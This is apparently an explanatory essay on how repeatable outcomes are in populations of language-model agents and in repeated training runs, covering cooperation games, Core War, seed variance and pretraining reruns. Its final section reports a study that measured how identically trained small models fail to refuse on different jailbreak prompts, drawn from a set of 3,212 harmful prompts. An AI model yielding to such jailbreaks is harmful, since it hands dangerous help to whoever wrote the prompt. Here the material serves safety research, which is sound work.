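Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. Each agent's first choice was unbiased, but the way it responded to its history already favoured M. Testing agents with an empty memory could not reveal this preference, because it appears only after repeated mismatches. The symmetry was therefore broken from the start, which made the outcome repeatable.

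The bias varied in strength. Claude's populations split 26 to 14, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so they may have been choosing more or less by chance. Claude's two letters were equally easy to overturn, which fits this explanation. Llama 3's split with the letters F and J was only 24 to 16, which is also weak evidence of bias.

The committed agents show how firmly expectation alone can hold a convention in place. A designer could use such agents to make a population adopt a particular letter, but the number needed depends on the model and the letter. With Llama 2, two-thirds of the population had to be committed agents to overturn M. Llama 3.1 populations that began in complete agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents, so a designer could not always preserve a convention by starting every run with it.

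Agents get the same reward whichever letter they all use. Generosity in a donor game is harder to sustain, because the giver loses something by giving even when everyone expects it.

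## Populations whose new members are written by a language model

A new organism in Avida is a copy of its parent with random errors. In some recent experiments, a language model writes each new member instead, often after reading about the members that did well. The model tends to write some kinds of member more often than others, and this tendency is the same in every rerun. If ten reruns produce the same traits, selection may have favoured those traits, or the model may have kept writing them regardless of what selection favoured.

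Some mutations in bacteria are also more likely than others, but not because their effects would look decent or sensible. A language model trained to be helpful could easily write generous strategies even when generosity doesn't help them survive.

### Ten generations of the donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents, all running on the same language model, play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents form pairs, and the donor in each pair chooses how much to give up. The recipient gets twice that amount. In the next round, the two switch roles and are paired with new partners.

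No two agents meet twice, so nobody can return a favour directly. But a donor sees what fraction the recipient gave away in the previous round, what fraction that agent's own recipient had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent can therefore benefit from giving only through its reputation. Everyone ends with 10 units if nobody gives anything, but if every donor gives everything, the average is 15 after the first round and doubles in each of the other eleven, reaching 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720.

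Before playing, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive and six new ones join. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and are instructed to modify this advice when they write their own strategies. Each run lasts ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up cooperation in three of its five runs and failed in two. Gemini 1.5 Flash also varied, and several of its runs improved and then crashed. GPT-4o declined in all five. In the conference version of *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2025), the charts of average final resources go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

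The 2024 paper's claim that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities" is too strong, because Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. The exact 95% interval for its success rate is 15% to 95%. GPT-4o failed in all five runs, which was the most repeatable result but is still compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

In the first generation, agents in Claude's two failed runs gave away 44% and 47% on average, against 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population whose initial generosity is below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. They may be right, but even if initial generosity had no effect, the three most generous starts would be the three successful ones one time in ten.

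Vallinder and Hughes considered three explanations for the differences between models. Claude's first strategies may be more generous. Claude's agents may also be better at withholding gifts from agents that give little, so that generous agents are more likely to survive. Or Claude may tend to write new strategies that are more generous than the ones it has just read, while GPT-4o writes less generous ones. The best run of each model contains some evidence for all three. They could not rule out the third, which doesn't require selection.

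The strategies show that the model adds some rules that give no selective advantage. One of Claude's first-generation strategies opens with a gift of 40%. One from the tenth generation opens with 62% and has several extra rules, including a random adjustment of up to two percentage points and an increase in all donations during the final 14% of rounds. The agents don't know how many rounds there are, so the increase never takes effect, and selection cannot have favoured it for what it does. Claude must have added the rule, which then survived alongside the parts of the strategy that did matter.

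### Newer models in a different game

Nobody appears to have repeated the donor game with newer models. The closest follow-up, by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), repeats a 2025 experiment by Richard Willis and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

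Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which a model from the same company turned into code. A population has twelve agents, each with one of these three attitudes, and for every match an agent draws a random strategy that fits its attitude. At each step, one agent replaces another with a copy of itself, and high-scoring agents are more likely to be copied. The run ends when all twelve agents have the same attitude. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. In the columns "with errors", each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

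| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 study) | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-4o (2025 study) | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
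| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

The first row shows how often each attitude would take over if all did equally well, which is its share of the starting population. In every other row, the first-column figure is well below this baseline, so selection worked against aggression.

Runs with the newer models still ended differently, though how much they differed depends on whether they are compared by strategy type or by behaviour. With an equal starting mix and no errors, 49% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs ended all cooperative and 49% all neutral. Claude's neutral strategies cooperate with each other almost always, as its cooperative ones do, so about 98% of the runs ended in cooperative behaviour. When eight of the twelve starting agents were aggressive and moves could go wrong, 60% of runs ended in aggression, so the runs then differed in behaviour too.

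Selection could also act only on the strategies the model had written. Claude's aggressive strategies earned only 1.9 points per round against cooperative ones, while cooperative strategies earned almost 3 against each other. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Claude criticise and rewrite its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 2.8 in the same matches, and the share of runs that ended in aggression rose from 2% to 23%. Part of the original tendency towards cooperation therefore arose because Claude had written the aggressive strategies badly.

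For the newer models, each of these percentages comes from 500 runs, but all 500 used the same 75 strategies. The percentages therefore measure how often selection gives the same result once the strategies exist, not what would happen if the model wrote a new set. Vallinder and Hughes suspected that the difference between Claude's runs began when the model wrote its strategies, so it remains unknown whether newer models would vary as much in the donor game.

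### Runs without selection

Agents that run on one model can be much more alike than people are. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma that human volunteers had already played on a network. The experiment had no generations or selection. Cooperation differed markedly between models. The researchers then examined a version of Llama 4 more closely because its average cooperation rate was closest to the volunteers'.

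When every player was linked to four neighbours, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.170 among people and 0.069 among Llama agents. Giving the agents different personas, or varying how randomly the model chose its words, made little difference. Such a population is closer to many copies of one player than to a group of different players, so two of these populations may behave alike because they contain the same player.

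An experimenter can measure the model's contribution by removing selection and keeping everything else the same. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), using populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents answered one arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds, typically multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question.

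Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent broke even if it got 80% of its answers right in the first market, or averaged 100 tokens per answer in the second. The average agent in the first round was far from breaking even in either market and would have run out of money in about five rounds.

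When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents and asked Claude to rewrite its prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the Claude instance that rewrote their prompts was told how the market paid. In a third, neutral condition, no agent earned or paid anything, and the program replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Any consistent change in these neutral runs had to come from how Claude rewrites prompts.

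Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points with selection, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, which had no selection (third row), so selection may not explain the whole rise. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the test statistic implies that accuracy went up in at least seven of the ten neutral runs, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out a bias. Claude probably tends to turn a short prompt into a longer one that asks for more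 careful work.

Final accuracy was 27 points higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral runs, a significant difference. Claude's rewriting of the prompts may explain the rest of the rise, though perhaps not all of it, because prompts in the neutral runs had been rewritten more. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average. Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute the higher token use in the accuracy market to selection, because it was not significantly above the neutral level.

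The evidence for selection is strongest in the token market. Accuracy there ended 57 points lower than in the neutral runs, so selection overcame a tendency in the opposite direction. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The founders had different prompts, but their descendants came to behave in much the same way, with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". The most accurate token-market run ended no higher in accuracy than the least accurate accuracy-market run.

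The collapse in accuracy was repeatable, although nobody had selected for it. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents, because Claude gets more of these sums right when it writes out its working. The market's penalty on words eliminated the working and, with it, most of the right answers. Selecting for one trait can therefore produce a second, unwanted one just as reliably if the model's behaviour links the two.

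The same control would work for the donor game. An experimenter could choose the six survivors at random instead of by wealth and let new agents read their strategies as before. If Claude's donations still rose over ten generations, the way it rewrites strategies would explain at least part of the original rise. If donations stayed level or fell, selection would be the better explanation.

### Programs that fight for memory

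Selection can also come from the members themselves, if each new one has to beat those that came before. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs share a simulated memory, a ring of typically 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator treats code and data alike, so a program can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own. Each program runs as one or more processes, or threads. A process dies if it executes a certain kind of instruction, and a program is eliminated when all its processes have died. Some programs scatter these deadly instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for opponents before attacking.

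In a battle of N programs lasting T steps, the programs still alive at each step share N/T points equally. Suppose one of two programs kills the other halfway through. Each has collected half a point by then, and the survivor collects a whole point in the second half, so it wins 1.5 to 0.5. A program therefore gains by staying alive and by eliminating others early.

A run starts with one program written by a person. In the first round, GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies programs to find one that defeats it. In the second round, it looks for a program that does well against both the original and the first winner. This continues for many rounds, with each new winner added to the opponents. Within a round, the search sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use, and keeps the best of each type, because a weak but unusual program may lead to a strong one.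 When Kumar and colleagues dropped this sorting, the search produced worse programs.

Each of the 96 independent runs began with a different human-written program, so they were not reruns from one starting point. They are more like the experiment that moved different bacterial clones to maltose than like Lenski's twelve flasks, and they test whether differences in the starting program last.

Kumar and colleagues measured the behaviour of each round's winner by having it fight 317 human-written programs one at a time and listing its 317 scores. To compare code, they gave the text of the winner's program to an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each round, they calculated how much each of the two lists varied across the 96 runs.

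As the rounds went on, the programs GPT-4.1 mini wrote became more general, defeating or tying with a growing share of the human programs. Their behaviour also varied less between runs, while their code varied about as much as before. Blount and colleagues had found the same contrast between fitness and genes in laboratory populations.

Kumar and colleagues call the convergence weak, for two reasons. It doesn't appear in every run and shows up only as a statistical trend across many. It is also very slow. They fitted a logarithmic curve, which for the variance V after t rounds has the form

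V = a − b ln t

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore lowers the variance by the same amount, b ln 2. If one doubling removed 5% of the initial variance, removing all of it would take 20 doublings, or about a million rounds. Programs also changed more slowly as a run went on, but this is partly a result of the method. A program in round 2 faces two opponents and a program in round 20 faces twenty, so each added opponent matters less.

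The behaviour measure records only results, so two programs with similar scores against the same 317 opponents may still fight in different ways. The code measure is also indirect, since it judges similarity by another model's embeddings of the text. Those embeddings do contain relevant information, because Kumar and colleagues could use them to predict 46% of the variation in how general the programs were.

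GPT-4.1 mini supplied the changes in all 96 runs, and the main experiments include no comparison without a language model or without selection. The model's preferences might therefore explain the convergence, but they can't explain the programs' strength. A program that the model wrote in one attempt defeated 1.7% of the human programs on average, whereas one evolved against a single opponent defeated or tied with 27.9%. If the model had been rewriting everything in its favourite style, the code should also have become more alike, but it didn't. This makes selection the more likely cause, although the model might still prefer certain tactics and write them in many different ways. Runs in which programs advanced at random, regardless of their fight results, would help to settle this.

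### How far a designer can count on cooperation

The runs in Core War converged on fighting ability, which the game rewards directly. Cooperation is harder to get because selection often favours whoever exploits it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this depends on group size. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, telling them to serve either the group or themselves. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game.

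They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two instructions. After playing, a user compared scores with another user and was more likely to copy the other's choice if it had earned more. In the public goods game, each unit contributed is doubled and shared equally by the whole group. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the resource game, players harvest a stock that recovers only if enough of them hold back.

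The table shows how many users were still choosing the group-minded instruction after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
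| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish players prevailed in all three games when groups were large. Willis and colleagues think cooperation did better in small groups because some of them happen to consist entirely of group-minded players, who then outscore everyone else. If half the players are group-minded, this happens in one out of 16 groups of four, and in practically no groups of 64. But cooperation gained little even in small groups. Occasional random switching between the two instructions would by itself keep the group-minded share at 50% on average, and only the resource game with groups of four ended above that.

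Here the models supplied their strategies once, before selection began, and users then switched between the instructions without any bias. Any cooperative tendencies the models had did not prevent selfishness from taking over in groups of 64. In the donor game, Claude wrote new strategies in every generation, so it could keep adding generosity. A designer who relies on this has to assume that selection will not eventually overpower the added generosity, as it overpowered accuracy in the token market.

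She could also add an institution that helps people cooperate, such as costly punishment. Vallinder and Hughes tested this by letting donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. More of Claude's runs then improved, but Claude punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so the punishments are very unlikely to have been the reason. Gemini punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar problem in a public goods game with eleven models, where contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

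It would be simpler to start several populations and keep a good one, since success in the donor game is easy to recognise from a population's wealth. But the populations ran for only ten generations. Some of Gemini's looked promising before they crashed, and nobody knows whether Claude's successful ones would have lasted another ten or a hundred generations.

Replays could show how much the outcome depends on the opening strategies. An experimenter could save the twelve opening strategies from a successful Claude run and from a failed one, then restart from each set twenty times. If the first set nearly always led to cooperation and the second almost never did, a designer could reuse the good set instead of hoping for another. Longer series of runs are also affordable, since one Claude run cost $10.21. A series of 59 successes in a row, which would put the failure rate below 5%, would have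 cost about $600.

Even that record would apply to only one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved almost exactly like Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the prisoner's dilemma when attitudes started in equal numbers, but OpenAI's models changed a good deal. Without errors and with an aggressive majority at the start, aggression took over in 66% of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini's.

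## Pretraining the same network again

Every run of the donor game used the same finished model, so any habits Claude had were present in every run. But a language model comes from a training run that could have turned out differently.

The first and longest stage of that run is pretraining, when a network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Researchers pretrain one design on the same text several times to see which traits return. This is expensive, so much of the evidence comes from small language models, image classifiers and models that researchers have only partly retrained.

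### What differs between two runs

Two runs of one training recipe can differ in their initial weights and in the order of the examples. Many recipes also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping images, or switch off random parts of the network during training. The random seed controls all of these, but not rounding.

A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor divides a sum among many parallel units and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. Two runs with the same seed can therefore take slightly different training steps.

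*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) found a 0.003% difference in the output of one such operation. Programmers can force these operations to give the same result every time, but this reduces speed by about 15%.

Summers and Dinneen tested which source of chance matters most. For each source, they trained a small network 100 times to sort photographs into ten categories, varying that source and holding the others fixed. In a last set of runs, they changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent.

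| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level operations on the processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| The last digit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

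Each source of variation had about the same effect as all of them together. Training amplifies any difference, however small, until the runs differ about as much as they would have with a larger one. In one pair of runs that differed only in the last digit of one weight, accuracy was 41% in one run and 31% in the other after three passes through the data. By the end, both had reached about 90%. Although the runs finished with similar scores, as many as half of each network's mistakes were on images that another run got right.

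The amplification occurs only in networks with at least one hidden layer between input and output. Without one, the loss landscape has a single valley, like the bowl in Beatty's marble example, and changing the last digit of a weight changed none of the final predictions.

### How quickly the sensitivity fades

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect of a small change to a network depends on when in training it happens. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen moment, copied it, and changed the copy slightly. They then finished training both networks with the same data order and other random choices, so any difference at the end came from that one change.

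To tell whether two trained networks had ended in the same valley, they mixed the two sets of weights, w and w′, in every proportion α between 0 and 1. The *loss barrier* is the largest value of

L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′)

which is how much worse a mixture performs than the average of the two networks, weighted in the same proportions. If both lie in one valley, the mixtures work about as well as the originals and the barrier is close to zero. If there is a ridge between them, some mixture has a high loss.

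At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to produce a large barrier. The same change made 0.5% of the way through had much less effect. Halfway through, only a very large change, a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier. So the early steps can determine which valley a network ends in, as early mutations can determine which peak a population climbs.

Two networks that compute the same thing could have a barrier between them just because their neurons are in a different order, so Altıntaş and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as they could. The barriers remained, and the researchers conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions.

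Summers and Dinneen had found that sensitivity lasted much longer. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then reintroduced chance, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as if chance had operated from the start. The results may differ partly because Altıntaş and colleagues made a single change, whereas Summers and Dinneen left a source of chance running for the remaining 450 passes. The choice of measure probably matters more, because earlier experiments with continuing noise had also found that barriers disappear after the first few passes. Two networks in one valley can still give different answers to individual examples, so later chance events may change particular answers without moving a network to another valley.

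The seed's effect also depends on the training recipe. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 40 seeds on each of several tasks. On an arithmetic task, some runs learned the general rule thousands of passes earlier than others, while all 40 runs of an image classifier went through the same stages. Removing two standard stabilising features from the image classifier made its runs differ, and small changes to the recipe for the arithmetic task made the runs on that task more alike. Altıntaş and colleagues used a wider, shallower network and raised the step size more slowly at the start, which reduced the early sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

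### What returns in repeated pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public set of repeated pretraining runs. The team took five existing language models with 14 million to 410 million weights and pretrained each design nine more times, making 45 new runs. Each run started from new initial weights and used a new data order, but took 143,000 steps through the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. The team saved 154 snapshots of every run.

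The runs developed in much the same way. At every size, models began to do better than random guessing at around step 1,000 and did most of their learning by about step 10,000. Between then and step 100,000, accuracy dropped at every size except the largest, and most of all in the smallest models. Final accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. The models also picked up a strong bias towards male words at about the same stage. Scores on the bias tests varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, so it is not good evidence that the models' biases differed.

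Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both among the ten at the largest size. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, and they ended with lower accuracy. With two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate at that size could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The two outliers also don't establish that larger models are less stable, because two outliers scattered at random over the 50 runs would land in the same size group about 18% of the time.

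The outliers' weights followed an unusual course well before their accuracy fell, and models of how smaller networks develop could identify these outliers. But the prediction became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late for developers to use it to abandon bad runs before paying for most of the training.

Models with similar scores again gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how often models trained from different seeds agreed on individual questions. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models each choose all four options equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. The early peak is probably misleading, because the models seem to have been choosing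 the same wrong answers then.

The same mistake can also appear in every run. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in pretraining, models give "John" a higher probability than "Mary". At the worst point, the original 160-million-weight model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 32% of sentences, where guessing would give 50%. The model's overall loss fell throughout, and its accuracy on these sentences later rose to nearly 100%.

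Dahiya and Blondin looked for the same error in nine reruns of this model. Three had a new seed, three changed only the data order and three changed only the initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, with low points between 14.7% and 36.3%. With only nine runs, the true share of reruns that avoid the error could still be as high as 28%, and the runs were not fully independent because some shared their initial weights or data order. Even so, neither the initial weights nor the data order seems to cause the error.

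The likely cause is the order in which two abilities develop. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information between positions in a text. In three of the original models, some heads learned early to copy the repeated name forward, and another head learned only later to suppress it. When Dahiya and Blondin put the mature suppressing head's weights into the early model, that model's preference moved 35% to 68% of the way to its final value, depending on model size.

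Two separately trained copies of GPT-2, an older language model, developed the same abilities in the same order, but a different attention head did the suppressing in each. Similarly, in laboratory populations, fitness is more repeatable than mutations.

### How predictions converge and diverge

Comparing answers to test questions leaves out most of what a language model does, which is to assign a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities directly, using five of the ten runs at each size of PolyPythias. If one run assigns probability p(s) to token s and another assigns q(s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

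KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

where the sum covers all possible tokens. It is zero if the predictions are identical. If one run gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of runs and 4,662 positions in a text, and found four phases.

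| Training steps | Predictions of different runs | What the predictions reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly change | Every token is about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Quickly become more alike | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Quickly become less alike | Context, which each run uses differently |
| 2,000 onwards | Slowly become more alike again, mainly in larger models | Context, with growing use of earlier parts of the text |

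In the third phase, the runs grow less alike while all of them get better at predicting the text. Similarly, two people crossing a square field from one corner to the opposite one can move apart while both get closer to their goal. If the field is 100 metres on each side, they start together, about 141 metres from the goal. After each walks along a different edge to the next corner, both are 100 metres from the goal, but they are about 141 metres apart.

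Two models that predicted text perfectly would assign the same probabilities, so one might expect better models to be more alike. The larger models did converge faster in the last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. One of the five runs that Fehlauer and colleagues used at the largest size was an outlier from PolyPythias, so ordinary runs of that size may be even more alike than they measured.

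Convergence also varied by word. By the end of training, the runs largely agreed on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare words were further apart than before training began. A rare word appears in few examples and contributes little to the average loss, so training does less to make the runs agree on it. Cell size in Lenski's bacteria still reflected their evolutionary history for a comparable reason.

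### Equal scores, different rules

Some differences between runs are smaller than they look. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. With the smaller of two versions, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but most of this came from the particular questions in the test. On an unlimited supply of similar questions, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points. The best 15% of runs on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another. With the larger version, the differences were mostly real, and the same estimate was 2.08 points.

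More serious differences can appear on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Several rules may fit the training data equally well but disagree on cases it does not include. Researchers call a training process *underspecified* if it does not determine which of these rules the network learns. Such a process produced the adding programs that passed every test but disagreed at −3.

In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained network and used the same examples. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer added for the task and in how the program grouped the examples into batches.

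On familiar kinds of sentences, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although they contain the same words. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

A network that checks only whether the words match will get every such pair wrong, but it can do well on ordinary pairs, where shared words are often a good clue. Some runs relied on a rule like this, and others used grammar. Later work found that the two groups lay in separate valleys of the loss landscape. The familiar score varied by only 1.2 points across the runs, so a designer choosing by it would not have seen the much larger difference.

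The shared pretraining therefore did not determine which rule the networks learned. In the experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues, pretrained networks withstood far larger changes than untrained ones, but more pretraining did not always help. On two of the language tasks they gave BERT, the networks pretrained longest were the most easily pushed into different valleys.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

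In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues show that runs can split into two groups, one that has an ability and one that lacks it. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most runs either did well on the 40-digit numbers or failed badly.

No single-layer network succeeded, even though such networks were perfect on the shorter numbers. With enough layers, some runs suddenly began to succeed, and the share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so an ability may seem to "emerge" at a certain scale when the next model happens to succeed, although the chance of success has been rising all along. The split between successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous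 measure of error, so it was not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong.

They then asked whether larger language models would show the same split. Pretraining such models many times would have cost too much, so they took two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, and continued training. They did this 80 times for each model and mixture of data. When 10% of the data consisted of multiple-choice questions, the runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights fell into two groups. One scored close to 0% because it didn't give answers in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher.

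Using a larger model removed the split in that comparison, but the 1.5-billion-weight model still split when it had fewer multiple-choice questions to learn from. The smaller model stopped splitting once these questions made up more than 20% of its data. Larger models seem to need fewer of these questions before nearly every run learns the format. These runs shared almost all of their pretrained weights, so they probably differed less than models pretrained from scratch would.

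A grammar experiment gave the opposite result. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every example fitted both of two possible rules. One moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English requires, and the other relies on word order, for instance by moving the first auxiliary. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

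The training text also contained ordinary sentences whose structure favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of these favoured the correct rule, models with three layers scored around 70% on the test sentences, applying neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent but did not all learn the same rule, so most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all these sentences favoured the correct one.

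The two results are consistent if the splits have different causes. The smaller Qwen runs failed to learn something that the data clearly rewarded, and a more capable network can fix that. In the grammar task, both rules fitted every training question, so even a better learner had no decisive reason to pick the right one. For that kind of split, adding examples on which the rules disagree would help more than using a more capable network. A designer could also train several models and keep one that follows the right rule, provided she has thought of sentences that distinguish the rules.

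### The largest models trained more than once

Companies rarely train a frontier model twice, and studies of how performance changes with scale usually have one run at each size. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues trained ten Llama-2-7B models from different seeds in 2024, each on 210 billion tokens. These models have 7 billion weights, about 17 times as many as the largest PolyPythias models, but are still small compared with frontier models. The snapshots from the runs are not public. Even if all ten runs succeeded at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

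Extrapolating from these sets to frontier models would be risky, because the effect of size depends on the trait. Larger PolyPythias models agreed more closely on the next word, but larger grammar models split more sharply between two rules. Nearly all of the tests also concern accuracy, grammar or arithmetic, so they give little direct evidence about dispositions such as refusing harmful requests, which also depend on post-training.

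## Refusal of harmful requests in models trained more than once

Refusing harmful requests is a value that many developers already try to instill in language models through post-training. Testing whether the same recipe would produce it twice requires repeating both pretraining and post-training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this with small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, and say they know of no earlier study that had. Every model they trained learned to refuse to a broadly similar extent, but models from different pretraining runs failed on different prompts.

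### How the study worked

Chang and colleagues started from 75 base models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had released. DataDecide had assembled 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own sources and filtering, and pretrained three models on each recipe, using different seeds. Every model has 1 billion weights and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens.

The team then gave each base model the same post-training. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations, and some of these examples contained refusals. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The team post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models.

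Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful prompts written to get past refusals. WildGuard, a language model, classified each response as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate for a prompt is the share of its responses that were not refusals.

One response per prompt would have been too few, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion weights, using 20 combinations of seed and sampling temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts (refused, partly answered or answered) on different tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from the full set only 92.5% of the time.

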